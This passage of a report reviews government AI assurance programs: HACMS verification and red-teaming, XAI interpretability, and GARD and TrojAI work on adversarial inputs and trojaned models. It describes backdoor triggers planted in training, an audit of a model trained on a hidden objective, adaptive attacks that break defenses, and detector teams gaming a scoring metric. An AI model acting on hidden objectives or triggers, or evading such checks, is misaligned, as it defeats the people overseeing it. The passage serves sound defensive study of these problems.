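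A separate Red Team, led by Draper Laboratory, attacked the vehicles before the work began and again after each of three phases. For each round, Fisher and colleagues gave the attackers six weeks and all the source code and design documents. The attackers had no physical access to the vehicle, and the program assumed that its hardware worked correctly. In the first round they took over all four original vehicles, according to the defense electronics association AFCEA. They could take control of the quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer.

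The Air Team then replaced most of the quadcopter's software. DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study, says that it rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines. The company Galois created a language called Ivory, whose compiler generates C code that cannot misuse memory, and rewrote the flight controls in it. The team proved that:

- the software was memory-safe, which rules out buffer overflows and similar errors;
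- the quadcopter would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials;
- any valid message that reached it would eventually get to the motor controller.

After six weeks, the Red Team had not broken into the new quadcopter. The new quadcopter had lost a little of the old one's functionality, including about a fifth of its ability to navigate by GPS.

The second phase was a more realistic test, since few manufacturers can replace all of their software. The engineers installed seL4 on the computer that handled communications and flight plans, and used it to separate the verified code from a partition running Linux and an unverified camera program. The Red Team received full administrator access to the Linux partition, as if it had already broken in. It could destroy the camera program but could not get out of the partition or disrupt the flight of either aircraft.

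For the last demonstration, the helicopter flew with two test pilots aboard while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that the attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety. DARPA also invited hackers at DEF CON 2021 to try to take over a quadcopter. Program manager Ray Richards said in Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Showcases Hacker Proof Software at 2021 DEF CON* (2021) that none succeeded.

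### What the proofs left out

DARPA's case study says that nobody has ever successfully hacked the system. The Red Team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), found "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but also that vulnerabilities remained.

Some failures came from wrong specifications. One aircraft left its verified geofence because the specification did not match what its designers wanted. A ground vehicle could be made to hit obstacles because its model of its own braking was poor. DARPA had also excluded much of communications security from the program early on, and weaknesses remained there. Non-experts sometimes misunderstood what a tool had verified and believed they had more protection than they did.

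DARPA's claim is fair if "hacked" means taking over the flight controls remotely. But Draper's findings are more useful for AI safety, because a geofence is about as simple as a safety rule can be, and specialists with years of funding still wrote one that failed.

CompCert had already shown the same pattern. In 2011 John Regehr's group tested C compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs. The few in CompCert were in a part that Leroy had not verified and in the model of the hardware. The group found no errors in the verified core after about six years of processor time.

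### Why proofs were too expensive

Fisher and colleagues list the effort behind several verified programs, and the ratios below follow from their figures:

| Program | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per code line | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 | 13 |
| certiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 | 1 |
| RockSalt sandbox | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | under 2 |

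Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's developers, warns in *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) that lines of proof are a poor measure of work. In the table, for example, the certiKOS team wrote a fifth as much proof per line of code as the seL4 team, but its programmers completed only about two and a half times as much code per year.

Person-years are a better guide. Of seL4's thirteen, eleven went into the proof. If a specialist costs $200,000 a year, which is an assumption, the proof cost

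11 × $200,000 / 10,000 lines = $220 per line.

At $220 per line, a full correctness proof for the quadcopter's 80,000 lines would have cost $17.6 million, nearly the Air Team's whole budget. A program of a million lines would have cost $220 million and taken 1,100 person-years. According to a 2006 survey, there were fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts in the world.

HACMS avoided this expense by proving less. Ivory ruled out certain errors automatically, and seL4 made it unnecessary to verify the camera software.

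Formal verification was cheap compared with the strict certification that some buyers already paid for. Trustworthy Systems cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at a high level, or about $8.7 million for a program of seL4's size. Other buyers compared verified code with ordinary software, and Heiser estimated in *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) that verified code cost two to three times as much. Verified programs also took longer to reach the market and usually ran slightly slower.

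### What lasted

The seL4 team released its kernel as open source in 2014, and most of the quadcopter's code is public too. DARPA continued the work in a program called CASE and reports using the tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. In 2023 DARPA named HACMS its most impactful program from ten years earlier. Fisher went on to lead ARIA, a British funding agency whose Safeguarded AI program is building a verification toolkit.

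Adoption is harder to find outside DARPA's circle. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would start requiring proofs, so that contractors would learn the methods and use them in products such as pacemakers. Klein (2016), a leader of the seL4 proof, described verification as "still far from mainstream" in the talk *Proof Engineering*. Yao (2026) wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that its cost still kept it rare in production software.

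Amazon is an important exception. It has verified the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps its cloud customers' programs apart. *Isabelle/HOL* describes the proof, which is a quarter of a million lines long and uses the same proof assistant that the seL4 team used. But Amazon was already using formal methods for its own reasons during HACMS, and Fisher and colleagues cite this as a sign that the field was ready. DARPA's program probably made verified systems more practical and gave the field its best demonstration, but it does not seem to have persuaded many manufacturers to change how they wrote software.

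### Assured Autonomy and CLARA

The HACMS proofs covered code in which engineers had spelled out what the vehicle should do. A neural network has no such code to inspect, because its behavior depends on numbers set during training, often millions or billions of them.

DARPA turned to this problem in 2017 with Assured Autonomy, a program for vehicles with learned components. Its goal was "continual assurance", in which engineers would gather evidence of safety during design and keep checking it while the vehicle ran. One test case was a Boeing neural network that estimated from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft was from the runway's centerline. Engineers added monitors that compared the network's estimates with other evidence. If the estimates looked unreliable, a simpler controller could slow or stop the aircraft. This design resembles the partitions in HACMS because the safety argument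 depends mainly on the code around the network.

Other researchers tried to prove things about networks directly. A typical property is local robustness. For an input x and a small distance ε, the researcher tries to prove that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within ε of x,

so that no tiny change to an image, for example, can alter the network's answer. In many networks each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. A network of n such neurons can therefore behave in up to 2ⁿ different ways, each of them simple to analyze. In 2017 a group at Stanford proved properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each had just 300 neurons, but 2³⁰⁰ is about 10⁹⁰. The group succeeded because its solver could rule out huge numbers of combinations at once. Large language models have vastly more neurons, and a proof of local robustness would not show that the original answer was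 right.

DARPA's next approach, described in its *ANSR*, was a program that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning and collects several kinds of evidence about safety. A newer program, Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), requires a proof for each conclusion a system reaches. DARPA's *CLARA* criticizes industry for tacking reasoning tools onto language models and describes this as a limited safeguard. DARPA called for proposals in February 2026 and planned to start work that June. Awards are worth up to $2 million each over 24 months, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*.

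*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, the program manager's briefing for applicants (Grosof, 2026), requires teams to combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning, and later to add another kind of learning. Every output must be verifiable, and the system must make no more errors than the best existing one.

The computing time must also grow at a manageable rate, which is difficult when the logic involves probabilities. Assigning a probability to every combination of 600 true-or-false statements takes 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers, far more than any computer could store. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, it takes only 60 × 2¹⁰, or 61,440. The program depends on finding such structure in real problems.

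Even if CLARA succeeds, its proofs will be only as reliable as the networks' outputs. Grosof cites DeepProbLog, an existing system in which a network can read handwritten digits and logical rules add them. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, the system can still give a valid proof of the wrong sum. One of Grosof's military examples is a rule against firing too close to a school bus. A proof can show that the system followed the rule, but the system still depends on a network to recognize the bus.

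### Proofs written by AI

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs because a small, trusted program checks every step. If a step is invalid, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Around the same time, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager".

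The time and cost of formal verification fell quickly in 2026. Lean (2026), a presentation about the Lean proof language, describes how Ilya Sergey verified a safety check for a smart-contract language in 27 working days with AI help, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. In another project, Tobias Philipp supervised an agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software with proofs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026) puts the cost of supervision at between a twentieth and a fortieth of the cost of verification by hand, though the proofs missed several critical defects.

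By the fall, AI companies were working on a scale that no public program had attempted. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). At the seL4 team's rate of about 44,000 lines per person-year, that would have taken roughly 4,000 person-years, though the comparison is loose because AI-written proofs may be wordier. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had proved key security properties of the main library of the messaging app Signal, in 6.5 million lines.

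Both projects verified existing code, which Fisher and colleagues had advised against, instead of writing code and proof together. Some of the people on the projects came from academic verification. Nickolai Zeldovich, who worked on the Anthropic project, and Tej Chajed, who worked on the Google DeepMind project, had helped build a verified file system called FSCQ.

The new proofs have limits much like those of HACMS. Anthropic's proofs cover crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks at 239 entry points. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply to inputs under 64 megabytes on a modeled processor and operating system. A library could meet all of these guarantees and still give wrong answers. The Signal proofs go further, but they depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor models that people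 have to trust, more than twice the length of seL4's code.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They work for a verification company that sells such expertise, but Draper's 2017 findings support their conclusion. A program manager today would probably gain little by paying for better provers, which AI companies are developing anyway. A small budget would be better spent on precise, shared specifications for AI sandboxes and permissions.

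### Verifying the software around a model, and the model itself

Much of an AI system is ordinary software, including the sandbox that confines an agent, the code that grants it access to files, and the program that passes its commands to other tools. Engineers can verify all of this with existing methods. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had a model formalize the company's toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 bug fixes. HACMS is an encouraging precedent because seL4 held back skilled attackers who had full control of the neighboring partition. A verified sandbox could confine a misbehaving model in the same way, provided the hardware works and nobody has left a permitted route to the outside.

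However, confinement doesn't make the model's answers safe. A confined chatbot can still give dangerous medical advice, and proving that it never will is a much harder problem.

Proofs about large models are possible in principle, because a trained network that receives inputs of limited length is a finite calculation, and a computer could check every case. Optimists expect AI to make such proofs practical by finding shortcuts, as it has for ordinary software. Max Tegmark of MIT and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 that AI could extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as conventional code, which would be easier to verify. This would work well for skills that amount to a neat procedure, but much of what a language model knows may have no compact form.

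Another option is to verify each output instead of the model, as Google DeepMind did with the Signal proofs. This works very well for code and mathematics, where people can specify what a correct result is. It helps little with advice, persuasion or plans, whose effects depend on how people respond.

Even with better provers, proving that an AI system's actions are harmless would require a complete definition of harm, which nobody has, and an accurate model of the world in which the system acts. The HACMS ground vehicle hit obstacles because its engineers had not modeled its brakes well enough, and brakes are far simpler than a hospital or a stock market. Proofs of narrow properties, such as the robustness of a small component, will probably become more common, but proving that a general-purpose model behaves safely in the open world seems impossible until someone finds a way to write the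 specification.

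## Interpretability and the Explainable AI program

DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program took up the question of why a neural network answers as it does, which proofs about the surrounding software don't show. According to XAITK, the website of the program's software toolkit, DARPA formulated the program in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. David Gunning was its founding program manager. DARPA described Assured Autonomy, its program for vehicles with learned components, as an outgrowth of XAI.

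XAI is the closest precedent for a public program that steers AI research toward interpretability. It produced useful experiments on how people respond to explanations, but the interpretability methods that frontier companies use today came mostly from outside the program.

### An assumed trade-off

Early AI programs reasoned with logical rules and could print the steps behind a conclusion. Neural networks worked much better, but nobody could read their reasoning this way. DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Deep learning often predicted best and was the hardest to explain, while decision trees were easy to follow but less accurate. Gunning illustrated this with a graph that placed methods along the two scales. The graph was "notional", meaning that the positions were assumed rather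 than measured.

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, give a small example of why networks are hard to read. Suppose a model predicts an apartment's rent y from its area x₁ and its number of bedrooms x₂:

y = 2.1x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 500

Anyone can see that a larger apartment costs more. Now suppose that another model first calculates two intermediate quantities:

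z₁ = 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 232
z₂ = 1.4x₁ + 2.8x₂ − 500
y = 0.2z₁ − 0.4z₂ − 125

Multiplying this out gives y = −0.48x₁ − 0.96x₂ + 28.6. The second model predicts lower rents for larger apartments, which is hard to spot in the original equations. A deep network may have millions of intermediate quantities with nonlinear steps between them, so nobody can simply multiply it out.

Gunning wanted explanations for the people who would use an AI system, such as intelligence analysts, more than for the engineers who built it. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, write that DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" partly because of this interest in human psychology. The call suggested three strategies:

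- **Deep explanation** changes a neural network so that its parts are easier to understand, or trains a second network to explain the first one's decisions.
- **Interpretable models** replace the network with something more structured, such as a list of rules or a model of causes and effects.
- **Model induction** treats the system as a black box, tries many inputs, and fits a simpler model to the results.

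In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for applicants, Gunning (2016) expected eight to twelve development teams, each costing $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA chose eleven, led by universities and companies such as Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Raytheon BBN. A twelfth team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the development teams, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million.

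DARPA gives the program's fiscal 2017 budget as $11.1 million. Its *RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. The total before the final year is about $73 million, somewhat more than the estimated cost of HACMS.

### Two challenge problems and no common score

The teams worked on two challenge problems, data analytics and autonomy. In data analytics, a system picks out events of interest from video, images and text, and an analyst decides which ones to pursue. In autonomy, a system learns by trial and error to control something like a simulated drone, and an operator decides which missions to give it. Three teams worked on both problems, three on autonomy alone, and five on data analytics alone.

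DARPA's speech researchers had been able to score their systems by computer. Gunning and Aha wrote that this would be convenient for explanations too, but that the real measure was how much an explanation helped its user. This required experiments with people. The Naval Research Laboratory, the program's evaluator, asked the teams to compare four conditions:

1. Users work with the new system but see no explanations.
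2. They see an explanation for every decision.
3. They see only partial explanations, so that researchers can tell which features help.
4. They work with the best existing system that cannot explain itself.

The fourth condition was included because making a system explainable could also make it less accurate, and its users might then do worse overall even though the explanations helped them.

Researchers then measured how satisfied the users were, how well they could predict the system's behavior, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system at the right times. Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure but probably the least informative. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), which sets out the psychologists' proposals, warns that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems. It recommends testing understanding directly, for example by having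 users judge an explanation and then compare their judgment with an expert's.

DARPA had planned for the teams to choose their own test problems for the first 18 months and then compete on common ones. By 2019 Gunning and Aha were saying that the developers and the evaluator would select the later problems. Charles River's final study used a game scenario it had built itself. XAI doesn't seem to have produced an equivalent of the word error rate, so a team with a better method had no simple way to prove it to the others.

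### What the user studies found

Druce and colleagues at Charles River began with an agent that had learned to play Amidar, a 1980s arcade game. The agent usually finished most of the first level and seemed to dodge enemies at the last moment. The team wanted to explain its moves with counterfactuals, such as "it would have gone straight on if the enemy had not been there", but their software could not produce a sensible one.

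After a lot of debugging, they began to suspect the agent. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player, and each time the agent's score plummeted. It had memorized good moves for familiar situations, so there was no general rule to explain. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a more recent case in which models trained on planetary orbits can fail to apply Newton's laws to new problems because they rely on narrower shortcuts.

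The team's final study used a small battle in the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants defended a base with ten marines in two groups and could hand one group to an AI. The researchers had designed the AI to fail in about a third of the rounds. Under one of their hidden rules, it failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

Participants did not get significantly better at predicting or using the AI until they had seen explanations of its behavior. Afterward, they learned when to switch it on, and many positioned their own marines to lure enemies out of the area where the AI would fail. Because the researchers had planted the failures, they could check whether the explanations conveyed those failures. But participants saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

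Participants needed a lot of help to benefit from the explanations. An earlier version of the study had limited success because the scenario was too complicated for a newcomer to learn in about an hour. Even in the simpler version, some participants rejected correct explanations, saying no human would fail that way. Others said the AI was "scared of the big enemies". The researchers had to guide participants through the explanations and have them read each one aloud.

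Researchers at Oregon State tested two ways of explaining an AI agent's choices in another strategy game. One was a heat map of what had influenced the agent's choice, and the other showed the rewards it expected from each option. Each of the 124 participants saw one, both or neither, and no version was clearly best.

Gunning and three colleagues published a retrospective on the whole program in 2021. They counted about 12,700 participants in the teams' user studies, most of whom took part online without supervision. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. They improved performance only if the task was hard enough for users to need help, and they could hinder users if they took too much effort to understand.

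The retrospective also revised the program's assumption that accuracy and explainability trade off against each other. Some systems became more accurate when researchers trained them to produce explanations, perhaps because this gave them more to learn from. The trade-off is therefore not a general law, although this doesn't show that the most capable model can always be made easy to understand.

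All of these results are now old. Most of the systems were small game-playing agents or image classifiers, so the studies are still useful evidence about how people react to explanations but provide little evidence about whether the methods would work on a frontier model.

### Explanations that do not match the model

The best-known method of model induction is LIME, which three researchers at the University of Washington published in 2016. Scientific American illustrates the general approach with a programmer who cuts up a picture of a cat and feeds the pieces to a network one at a time. LIME hides many random combinations of pieces, records the network's confidence each time, and fits a weighted sum to the results. It presents the pieces with the largest weights as the explanation.

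The weighted sum can be wrong about the network. Suppose a network is 90 percent confident that it sees a cat if either the ears or the whiskers are visible, and 10 percent confident if neither is. The weighted sum that best fits the four possible cases, counted equally, is:

confidence ≈ 0.3 + 0.4 (if the ears are visible) + 0.4 (if the whiskers are visible)

| Visible | Network's confidence | Weighted sum |
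|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Ears only | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Whiskers only | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1.1 |

From this explanation, a user would expect covering the cat's ears to lower the network's confidence by 40 points. It would not lower it at all, because the whiskers are enough. The numbers are invented, but the problem is general. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) points out that an explanation taken from a substitute model "inherently differs" from the way the AI system works.

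Two of DARPA's suggestions made this worse. In the call, DARPA proposed that systems might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations, and that a second network might explain the first network's decisions without identifying the features the first had used. Such a network might explain that a bird is a downy woodpecker because it has a red spot on its crown, even if the first network had recognized it by the tree in the background. A user would find this explanation convincing and not learn that the first network had mistakenly relied on the tree.

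In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps that are supposed to show which parts of an image a network relied on. They replaced the network's trained values with random numbers, erasing what it had learned. Some methods still produced nearly the same heat maps, so those maps could not have shown what the network had learned. Other methods, including the popular Grad-CAM, passed the test. David Jensen, who worked in the program on Charles River's team, also criticized heat maps. He co-wrote a 2019 paper arguing that heat maps of game-playing agents were better for exploring ideas than for explaining behavior.

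Cynthia Rudin of Duke University went further in 2019, arguing that an explanation that matched a black-box model perfectly would have to be the model itself, so people making high-stakes decisions should instead use models simple enough to read. She also argued that this does not usually reduce accuracy when the data consist of meaningful categories, such as a defendant's age and past convictions.

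Defenders of approximate explanations can reply that no readable model yet matches large networks at understanding images or language, and that a method like LIME works with whichever system performs best. An imperfect explanation can be useful if it helps someone predict failures, as it did in the StarCraft study. But this defense works only when researchers check the predictions, and most users of these tools have no planted failures to check them against.

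The explanation tool LIME was still widely used in 2026. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* criticizes it for failing to distinguish clearly between correlation and causation, and warns that explanation tools can highlight variables with no statistical relationship to the outcome. This is a serious fault for safety work because an auditor who trusts a misleading explanation may approve a dangerous model.

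### Whether DARPA moved the field

Papers on explainable AI multiplied from about 2017, when the program started. But deep learning was also growing very fast, and the label was not new. DARPA's call for proposals cites a 2006 paper called *Building explainable artificial intelligence systems*.

Much of the research was also under way before DARPA paid for it. DARPA's call for proposals cites LIME and a 2014 method for visualizing the layers of an image network. Researchers at Georgia Tech released Grad-CAM in October 2016, before the deadline for proposals, and later used it in the program as part of Raytheon BBN's team. In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington, which was not among the program's main teams, released SHAP, a popular alternative to LIME.

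European data law gave researchers another reason to work on explanations. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016, four months before DARPA's call, and the regulation took effect in May 2018. Its rules on automated decisions started a long argument about whether people had a "right to explanation". Banks and employers therefore had a reason unrelated to defense to want explanations.

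Data law and DARPA would probably have encouraged different research. Data law mainly concerns people affected by a decision, such as a refused loan, whereas DARPA paid for work on video, games and simulated drones, and for experiments with users. LIME and SHAP suit loan decisions, so their popularity is poor evidence of DARPA's influence. The large number of user studies is better evidence, because many machine learning researchers would not have run them without a sponsor that required them.

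The program may also have helped make AI explanations a prominent subject. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a program update (Gunning, 2017), shows 14 headlines on the subject from that year, five of which name DARPA, though Gunning chose the headlines himself.

Counting citations or acknowledgments of DARPA would not show how much it steered the field, since funded researchers have to acknowledge their sponsor whether or not it changed their plans. A better study would compare the later work of teams that won contracts with that of similar teams that applied and lost, but there doesn't seem to be one. On the available evidence, DARPA probably popularized the name "explainable AI" and made the field larger and more attentive to users, but did less to change the field's technical direction.

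### Where the companies' methods came from

The best-known interpretability work at frontier companies is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the calculations inside a network and describe them in terms people can understand. Much of it grew from research that Chris Olah and colleagues did inside AI companies. At Google in 2017, they published a way to generate images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. Olah then led a group at OpenAI that traced how neurons in an image network combine, for example how detectors for windows and wheels feed into a detector for cars. In 2021 Olah co-founded Anthropic, where the group began to study language models.

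Individual neurons in these models often respond to several unrelated things. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers and an independent group both tried to separate these meanings with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites the model's internal activity x as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction in the model's activity that ideally matches one concept, and each f is that concept's current strength. Training penalizes both errors in the sum and large values of f, so most of the strengths end up at zero. The mathematical idea goes back to vision research that neuroscientists published in 1996.

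The clearest link to DARPA is a method called Network Dissection, which Gunning's 2017 update features. Researchers at MIT compared the part of an image that activates a neuron with the parts that people had labeled as, say, lamps:

overlap score = area in both regions / area in either region

If the score is high enough across many images, they call the neuron a lamp detector. Like mechanistic interpretability, this method looks inside the network instead of fitting a substitute model to its outputs. The MIT group released the method shortly before the program began, building on its work from 2015. David Bau, the lead author, continued the research with the program's funding and in 2022 co-led influential work on finding and editing facts inside a language model. DARPA probably helped to sustain this line of research, though it did not start it.

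Some of the program's researchers later took roles at frontier AI companies. Gunning's update lists Anca Dragan on the Berkeley team, Zico Kolter on Carnegie Mellon's and David Duvenaud on SRI's. By the end of 2024, Dragan was leading AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, Kolter chaired the safety committee of OpenAI's board, and Duvenaud had worked on alignment at Anthropic. All three had strong reputations for other research, so their careers are weak evidence of the program's influence.

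Faithfulness is still a problem for mechanistic methods. A sparse autoencoder only approximates a model's activity, and its dictionary may not match the concepts the model uses. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simpler classifiers detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and decided to put less effort into the autoencoders. In 2026 DARPA still considered interpretability unsolved enough to make it one of AI Forge's three areas.

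The planted-flaw test has carried over better than most of XAI's techniques, although there is no sign that the companies got it from DARPA. In March 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective using tools that included sparse autoencoders. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it.

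## Robustness and the GARD and TrojAI programs

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity's (IARPA) TrojAI both paid for defenses against people who deliberately make AI systems fail. Both programs held their first meetings for applicants in February 2019. IARPA does for the U.S. intelligence agencies roughly what DARPA does for the armed forces. TrojAI planted hidden flaws in thousands of models so that researchers could practice detecting them. Anthropic later asked its teams to find one planted objective in a larger model.

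GARD dealt mainly with attacks on a finished model's inputs. A sticker on a tank, for example, might make a vision system identify the tank as a school bus. TrojAI dealt with sabotage during training, which leaves a model working normally until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears in its input. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but classifies anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

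### GARD's targets

Hava Siegelmann started GARD, and Bruce Draper was running it by 2021. DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), described 48 months of work in three phases. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are easy to fool, defenses that work against whole classes of attack, and a realistic way to test those defenses. It excluded research on defenses against a single attack.

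University and company researchers had been studying such attacks since about 2013. DARPA took its example of a baseline defense from this earlier work. Aleksander Madry's group at MIT had proposed in 2017 to train a model on the worst small changes an attacker could make to its inputs. The training looks for model settings θ that minimize the average, over many examples, of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ no larger than ε.

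Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and L measures how wrong the model is. The formula doesn't depend on any particular attack, so a model that does well on it should resist every method of finding a harmful δ. But the training was slow, and it gave no protection against changes larger than ε or of a different kind.

DARPA defined two scores from four measurements of a system's accuracy. N is its accuracy when nobody attacks it. The other three are its accuracy under attack: P with no defense, B with the baseline defense, and M with the new defense.

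share of lost accuracy recovered = (M − P) / (N − P)

gain relative to the baseline = (M − P) / (B − P)

By the last phase, DARPA wanted teams to recover more than 95 percent of the lost accuracy. It also wanted them to recover more than 3 times as much as the baseline for images and more than 100 times as much for sound and video. If a defense can at most restore all the lost accuracy, teams could meet the sound and video target only when the baseline recovered less than 1 percent of it.

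### Why a fixed test flatters a defense

Suppose a defender blurs every image slightly before it reaches the model. If an attacker who doesn't know this adds a faint pattern to fool the model, the blur removes the pattern and the defense passes the test. An attacker who learns about the blur can include it in the calculation and look for a pattern that survives. The blur adds some work for the attacker, but the model is as vulnerable as before.

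With invented figures, DARPA's scores for such a defense might look like this:

| | Known attack | Attack adapted to the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no attack (N) | 90% | 90% |
| Under attack, no defense (P) | 10% | 10% |
| Under attack, baseline defense (B) | 40% | 40% |
| Under attack, new defense (M) | 82% | 18% |
| Share of lost accuracy recovered | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Gain relative to the baseline | 2.4 | 0.27 |

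The new defense comfortably meets GARD's second-phase targets for images, 0.7 and 2, in the first column, but it is worse than the baseline in the second column.

Published defenses often failed against attackers who adapted to them. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses from a leading conference and broke six completely and one partly. Two years later Carlini and other researchers, including Madry, broke thirteen more. Many of the inventors had tried to test their defenses against adaptive attackers, but not hard enough.

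DARPA knew about the problem. Its call describes an arms race that defenders seemed to be losing, and warns that a weak attack could be used to game one of its auxiliary measures. Yet GARD relied only on published attacks and did not allow defense teams to develop new ones. The testing team could add attacks as they appeared and adapt them to new scenarios. DARPA may not have wanted to pay people to invent attacks, but the rule meant that a high score showed resistance mainly to attacks that had already been published.

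A program manager can rely less on a robustness score than on a word error rate. Speech doesn't change to defeat a speech recognizer, so an error rate that fell one year generally stayed down. A robustness score can collapse the day after a milestone review because somebody publishes a better attack, even though the defense hasn't changed. The HACMS program handled this problem better because its Red Team could study each new defense before attacking it.

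Partly for this reason, GARD's clearest results concern how to test defenses. When DARPA (2021) released the program's tools, it explained that researchers often believed a defense would stop many attacks, then found that minor variations defeated it. One tool, from Google Research, let people practice finding faults in a collection of deliberately flawed defenses. DARPA doesn't seem to have published the teams' final scores against its numerical targets.

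### TrojAI's hidden triggers

TrojAI began work in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of testing rounds that NIST ran with other government-funded laboratories. The rounds used the common task method, with NIST again as evaluator. For each round, NIST and the laboratories trained a set of models and put triggers in about half of them. Teams received some of the models, were told which ones had triggers, built a detector, and sent it to NIST as a sealed software package. NIST ran it on hidden models, on machines cut off from the internet, and posted the score on a public leaderboard.

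The testers built 19,264 models in total for the TrojAI rounds. A detector needs many examples of both clean and trojaned models, and few university groups could have afforded to build this many.

The main detection approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a model, without running it. Trigger inversion runs the model repeatedly and works backward to find an input that sets off the hidden behavior. It is slower but was arguably more successful.

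Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen sabotaged model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The average sizes are calculated from the report's totals.

| Round | Type of model | Average size | Models released for training | Weight analysis (one team) | Best trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
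| June 2020 | Image classification | 103 MB | 1,000 | – | 0.91 |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 325 MB | 120 | – | 0.92 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 295 MB | 121 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Simple game-playing agents | 0.3 MB | 238 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic | 61 MB | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 12,700 MB | 12 | – | 1.00 |

Size alone didn't decide the score, because both approaches failed on the fairly small network-traffic models. But the task, the trigger and the number of training examples also changed between rounds. Reese and colleagues kept the data and the type of trigger the same and found that weight analysis got worse as models grew. A small model has to change some of its weights a lot to learn a trigger, while a large one can spread the change over many weights, where it looks like ordinary variation.

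### Trouble with the scores

TrojAI at first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Calling a clean model 99.9 percent likely to contain a trigger incurs a penalty of 6.9, while calling it 90 percent likely incurs only 2.3. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers. One team got the best cross-entropy of its round with a detector that gave every model a probability of either 0 or 0.92, although another of its detectors was better at separating models with triggers from clean ones. In a different round, a team cut its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 while its ability to separate them hardly improved. The program eventually made how well a detector separates the two groups its main measure.

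The testers also ran detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. Several that did well on their own round did poorly on the others, although one team's detectors became more general with each round. Later analysis found that many detectors were very sensitive to details such as how fast a model had been trained, which a real attacker would not keep the same as in the competition.

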